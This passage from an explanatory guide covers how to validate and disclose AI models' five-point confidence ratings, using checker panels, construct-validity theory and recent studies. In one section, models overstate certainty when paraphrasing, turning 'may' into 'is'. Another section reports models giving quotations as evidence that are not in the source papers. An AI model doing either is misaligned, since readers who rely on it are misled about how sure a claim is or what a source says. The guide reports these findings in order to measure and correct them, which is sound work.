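| At least two of three object | 41% | 3% | 8 points |
| At least one of three objects | 82% | 27% | 11 points |

A majority vote catches slightly fewer errors than a single checker, because each checker misses more than half of them. It is better to look more closely at any claim that even one checker objects to, and then have a specialist settle the disputed claims. But the specialist won't see the errors that no checker noticed.

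Human checkers, like models, can make the same errors as each other. If 12 independent checkers each had a 56% chance of missing an error, they would all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But all 12 teachers missed the error about DNA, so a biologist would be a better addition to that panel than a thirteenth teacher. The checkers should also record their verdicts before discussing them.

### Recording reasons

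A verdict of "correct" doesn't show whether the checker read the source or just found the claim plausible. The tester can ask the checker to briefly note the source consulted, the passage that supports the verdict, and what they would have expected to find if the claim were false. The last note is meant to prevent checks that could succeed even if the code were wrong, such as rerunning the supplied example. A second person can then look for misread evidence without repeating the whole check.

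The form should ask the checker directly for a verdict on the model's answer. In the teaching-video study, the experts changed their own grades in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, so a tester who looked only at the revised grades couldn't have told which errors the experts had noticed.

Specific reasons are easier to verify than general ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI program to flag 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI, and people who examined each flagged mistake confirmed 263 (83%). Some of them may have agreed with the program too readily, as the freelancers did with GPT-4. The program also found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so a list of specific objections can't show that the rest of a paper is correct. People can also write convincing reasons for a verdict they reached by instinct, so the tester should look up a few of the cited passages.

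### What a check can settle on a contested question

If a historian who favours invasion as the explanation for the Bronze Age collapse rejects the model's claim that drought was the primary cause, the verdict is one more opinion. The correction for an imperfect checker doesn't apply, because it requires answers to the same kind of question that are known to be right or wrong, and here there are none. The tester can include the verdict in a panel's range of opinions, but shouldn't treat it as showing that the model made an error.

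A checker can still settle narrower points without deciding what caused the collapse:

| What to check | Example |
|---|---|
| Citations | Does the cited article exist, and does it report a drought around 1200 BC? |
| Arithmetic | Do the rainfall figures in the answer give the 20% fall that it states? |
| Omitted arguments | Does the answer deal with the evidence for invasion and earthquakes? |
| The rating's definition | If a 4 means that about 70% of historians would accept the claim, does the text of the answer fit that? |

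Citations and arithmetic have right and wrong answers, so the tester can plant errors in them, measure how many the checker catches, and correct the results for the errors the checker misses. An answer that passes these checks can still be wrong, because it can cite real articles accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Checking for omitted arguments takes more preparation. Before anyone reads the model's answer, the tester can ask one historian from each side of the debate to list the arguments that a fair answer should mention. The checker then compares the answer with the combined list, which is easier than noticing what is missing without one. The historians may disagree about which arguments are important, but it is usually clear whether the answer mentions a given argument.

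The last check is whether the rating follows its definition. If the answer describes historians as evenly divided but gives a rating of 4, the text and the rating conflict, whichever side is right. If the prompt told the model to decline to rate contested questions, giving any number breaks that instruction. Two checkers who disagree about the drought should still be able to agree on both points.

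## What may be claimed for a scale that has not been validated

Suppose a team has defined the five points and had a model rate 1,000 claims, but has run only some of the tests. The team cannot judge whether its scale is valid until it says what the ratings mean and what they are for. Under the standard definition, which *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use.

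### Testing an interpretation

The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They were writing about qualities such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no answer key. Their method is to work out what else should be true if an interpretation is right, and then check whether it is.

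In their example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also sweat at a threat to their money, but the result should be different if it measures ambition.

A tester can treat confidence ratings in the same way. They might reflect the chance that a claim is true, or only how often the topic comes up in the model's training text. To separate the two, the tester needs popular misconceptions and obscure truths. Here are some invented results:

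| Share of claims rated 4 or 5 | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Often discussed | 90% | 80% |
| Rarely discussed | 30% | 20% |

The share of claims rated 4 or 5 is 10 points higher for true claims than for false ones, and 60 points higher for often-discussed claims than for rarely discussed ones. An ordinary known-answer set could hide this. Suppose it has 100 often-discussed claims, of which 90 are true, and 100 rarely discussed claims, of which 50 are true. Then 84% of the claims rated 4 or 5 would be true, compared with 51% of the others, and the ratings would appear to separate true claims from false ones well.

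Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this fault construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that something other than the intended quality moves the scores. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where the scores leave out part of the intended quality. A confidence rating has this second fault if it depends only on how hard the question is and not on which answer the model gave.

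The invented ratings are a poor measure of whether a claim is true, but they would still help someone sort a similar batch of claims. Messick would include both facts in a single judgement of validity, along with the consequences of using the scores. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are different and shouldn't share a name. Whoever is right about the term, the team should report the two kinds of support separately, because a user could otherwise take a successful sorting test as proof that a 4 means 70%.

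Validity can also change. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, describes it as "a matter of degree, not all or none" and says new findings can raise or lower it. Scores depend on the respondent as well as the test, and a new version of a model is in effect a new respondent. Results from the old version are a reason to expect similar results from the new one, but the team has to check.

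### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends setting out every step between a score and its use, with the assumptions behind each step, and then judging whether they are plausible. For a five-point confidence rating, the steps give five claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each point has a definition | Wording and probabilities that the team fixed before collecting ratings | None |
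| The ratings repeat | Repeated ratings of saved answers, with a full table of counts | None |
| Higher ratings go with better answers on a known-answer set | Accuracy at each rating, AUROC and a test for a trend | Answers to similar questions |
| The ratings are calibrated on that set | Accuracy at each rating, compared with the probabilities fixed in advance | Enough answers at every rating |
| These results carry over to the target questions | Random checks of the target claims, or tests on sets that increasingly resemble them | Answers to some target questions, or an argument that the sets are alike |

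Without an answer key, a team can establish only that the points on the scale are defined and that the model's ratings are repeatable. Coherence checks and comparisons between models can give the team reasons to reject stronger claims, but can't confirm them.

The claims are ordered roughly by strength, but a stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. For example, the model that always said 66% was calibrated but didn't discriminate. The team should therefore list every claim it has evidence for, not just the strongest.

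The team could claim some discrimination from the earlier test on 200 known answers, but not calibration, because answers rated 5 were right 80% of the time rather than 90%. The team might then redefine a 5 as an 80% chance of being right. Cronbach and Meehl allow a tester to change an interpretation after a bad result, but they require fresh data to test the new one, because it was chosen to fit the old data.

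The last claim is the hardest because some target questions may have no available answers. Messick allows other evidence to carry more weight when one kind is unavailable, provided that it makes a compelling argument. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate such an argument with Strong's Vocational Interest Blank, a careers questionnaire that gives a separate score for each occupation. Most students with high engineering scores were working as engineers 19 years later. That result alone is weak evidence for the art scores, because artistic interests may settle at a later age. But if thirty scores had all predicted careers in line with the theory, Cronbach and Meehl think it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

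A team that found a model's confidence ratings matched its accuracy in thirty subjects would have some reason to trust the ratings in a new one. The argument is weaker for questions nobody can answer, because the thirty subjects all had known answers. For a contested question with no single correct answer, accuracy isn't defined, so testing more subjects would not help.

### A study that had to weaken its own claim

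*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) shows how a researcher can adjust a claim to fit the evidence. Caban argues that tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) accumulate errors across three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score keeps at most 42%. This multiplication assumes that the stages fail independently, and Caban presents it as a conceptual model, not a theorem.

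To examine the judging stage, Caban read 55 papers and recorded how each had measured agreement between raters. By his count, 80% used an unsuitable statistic, reported their statistic incompletely, or reported none. Three language models from different companies then coded the same papers without seeing his verdicts.

| What the four raters had to decide | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which agreement statistic the paper reports | 0.834 |
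| Whether the statistic suits the study, and if not, what is wrong | 0.536 |
| The same judgement, reduced to correct or incorrect | 0.549 |

Caban's minimum for exploratory work is 0.67, so his central judgement doesn't meet his own standard. The four raters' estimates of the share with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence weren't in the papers.

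Caban reports all this, then rests his argument mainly on a simpler finding, that 26 of the 55 papers had no agreement statistic that corrected for chance. The raters could check this by looking at each paper, and they mostly agreed. A reader who doubts them can check the same papers. The finding still isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure.

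The paper still reports the 80% figure, along with its range. A team could likewise publish its ratings with the evidence against them and base its conclusions on stronger evidence.

### Whether to publish the ratings at all

The main objection to publishing untested ratings is that people will do more with them than the evidence allows. Someone will calculate the average of 3.7 and use it to compare two models, although one model may simply tend to give higher numbers. Someone else will accept every claim rated 4 or 5. In the invented example, that rule accepts 650 claims, of which 85% are correct under key A but only 72% under key B, the same as in the whole batch. No one could tell from the ratings which key applies.

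Cut-offs can also spread beyond the work that produced them. Researchers studying AI judges often call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", but Caban points out that the label comes from behavioural research with human raters. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) object to treating a kappa above 0.8 as a pass mark, because the agreement a study needs depends on the task and the use. Caban also proposes a cut-off, a minimum of 0.70 for how closely simulated users should match real ones, but admits that it is a round number.

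But a model that leaves out the number will still write "probably" or "clearly", and readers will still guess how sure it is. Those words are harder to sort and score than a number with a definition, so mistakes in them are harder to correct. GRADE is evidence for both sides. It came into wide use despite its limited ability to predict which medical findings would last, but researchers could discover that limit only because reviewers had published grades to test.

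Cronbach and Meehl offer a more hopeful precedent, in which a poor standard helped to produce a good instrument. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. They came to trust the thermometer somewhat because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved better than touch, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature.

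The history of the thermometer is a good argument for starting with an imperfect scale, but the argument depends on the later tests. People kept making observations that could have shown their thermometers to be wrong. Ratings of unanswerable questions won't be tested in this way unless someone saves them and arranges the tests. A team that publishes ratings "for now", with no plan to test them, is relying on tests that haven't happened.

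Plain reasons may be more useful than a number. A checker who reads "Two excavation reports support this date, but both rely on the same pottery" knows where to look, which a rating of 3 doesn't show. A yes-or-no judgement, such as "check this before publishing", is also easier to test, because the marked answers fall into two groups instead of five. However, nobody can sort 1,000 paragraphs of reasons quickly, and a model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. A yes-or-no judgement also has a fixed cut-off, so a cautious user can't choose a stricter one.

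For ten claims, it seems best to skip the ratings and read the reasons. For 1,000, ratings are worth publishing if users treat them as a guide to what to check first. Cronbach and Meehl set a similar limit: until a test is validated, it can at best suggest conclusions for other evidence to confirm. The limit makes sense because worthless ratings do much less harm when they are used to decide what to check first than when they are used to decide what to skip. If the ratings are worthless, as under key B, checking the lowest-rated claims first is no worse than checking a random sample, but skipping the 250 claims rated 5 leaves 70 errors in place.

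### When a model rewrites a rated claim

A rating applies to a particular sentence, which may later be reworded. Suppose one model gives a 4 to "drought may have contributed to the collapse", and another model summarizes this as "drought contributed to the collapse". If the summary keeps the 4, the rating is now attached to a stronger claim that neither model has rated.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that such changes in certainty are common. They asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, or to rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. One paraphrase presented a lung disease as the explanation for an X-ray finding, when the original had given it only as a possible explanation. A sixth model compared the certainty of each original and its new version without being told which was which.

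Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the medical ones.

Repeated rewriting could make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models weren't reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate of change was lower for Claude Opus 4.7 (56%) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (75%), but slightly higher for GPT-5.4 than for its nano version.

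Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with meaning and factual content, only partly helped. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed in certainty. A team that looked only at the average might think the instruction had worked.

These percentages depend on a judgement that people find hard. When 129 people compared some of the same pairs, their agreement (alpha) was only about 0.25. The judging model matched the group's average view better than a typical person did, which makes it a reasonable substitute for one annotator but doesn't make the judgement precise. Belem and colleagues validated their own five-point scale for pairs of sentences that make the same claim, and they warn in a footnote that other uses would need separate validation.

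The study measured changes in wording, so it doesn't show what happens to numerical ratings. Ratings might change less than wording, because a program can copy a number exactly. But it shouldn't copy the rating if the claim has changed. The team should store each rating with its sentence and get a new rating after any rewrite.

### A disclosure for the 1,000 claims

Anyone who publishes the ratings should also publish a short account of them. Cronbach and Meehl ask that such an account give the proposed interpretation, how well the author thinks the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning. AI developers already use similar documents. Caban mentions Model Cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits, and EvalCards, which describe how it was tested. He would add a required entry for agreement between raters, and he advises saying plainly when nobody has assessed part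 of a test instead of inventing a number.

The disclosure below covers the invented batch of 1,000 claims about ancient history. Its known-answer results come from the earlier example with 200 answers, and its repeat results are new.

| Entry | What the team publishes |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the ratings | The chance that the claim is correct: 1 = about 10%, 2 = 30%, 3 = 50%, 4 = 70%, 5 = 90%. We chose these figures before collecting any ratings. A claim is correct if a specialist with full access to the sources would accept it as worded. |
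| Model and prompt | Exact model version, dates, settings and full prompt attached. The model rated each claim in a new conversation, without web access. It could decline to rate contested claims, and declined 40 besides these 1,000. |
| Ratings | 50 claims rated 1, 100 rated 2, 200 rated 3, 400 rated 4 and 250 rated 5. |
| Repeat test | The model rated 100 of the claims twice and gave 80 the same rating. Both runs used the five ratings in the same proportions as the full batch, so kappa is 0.72. Table of counts attached. |
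| Known-answer test | On 200 similar claims with known answers, accuracy was 30%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 80% for ratings 1 to 5. AUROC was 0.65 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.73). Only ten of these claims had a 1. |
| Tests not done | Random checks of the 1,000 claims; reworded prompts; a separate test on poorly documented periods; a test with popular misconceptions; comparison with later discoveries. |
| What we claim | The points have definitions, the ratings mostly repeat, and higher ratings generally went with better answers on the known-answer set. |
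| What we don't claim | That a 5 means a 90% chance of being correct, or that the known-answer results hold for these 1,000 claims. |
| Permitted uses | Deciding which claims to check first, and grouping claims for a random spot check. |
| Uses to avoid | Accepting any claim unchecked because of its rating; quoting a rating as a percentage; averaging ratings to judge the batch or compare models. |
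| Rewritten claims | A rating applies only to the exact sentence in the attached file. Delete it if the wording changes, and ask for a new one. |
| When to test again | A new model version, prompt, subject or language; web access; or more than 15 errors in 50 random checks of claims rated 5. If 80% of the 5s are correct, that many errors would occur only about 3% of the time. |
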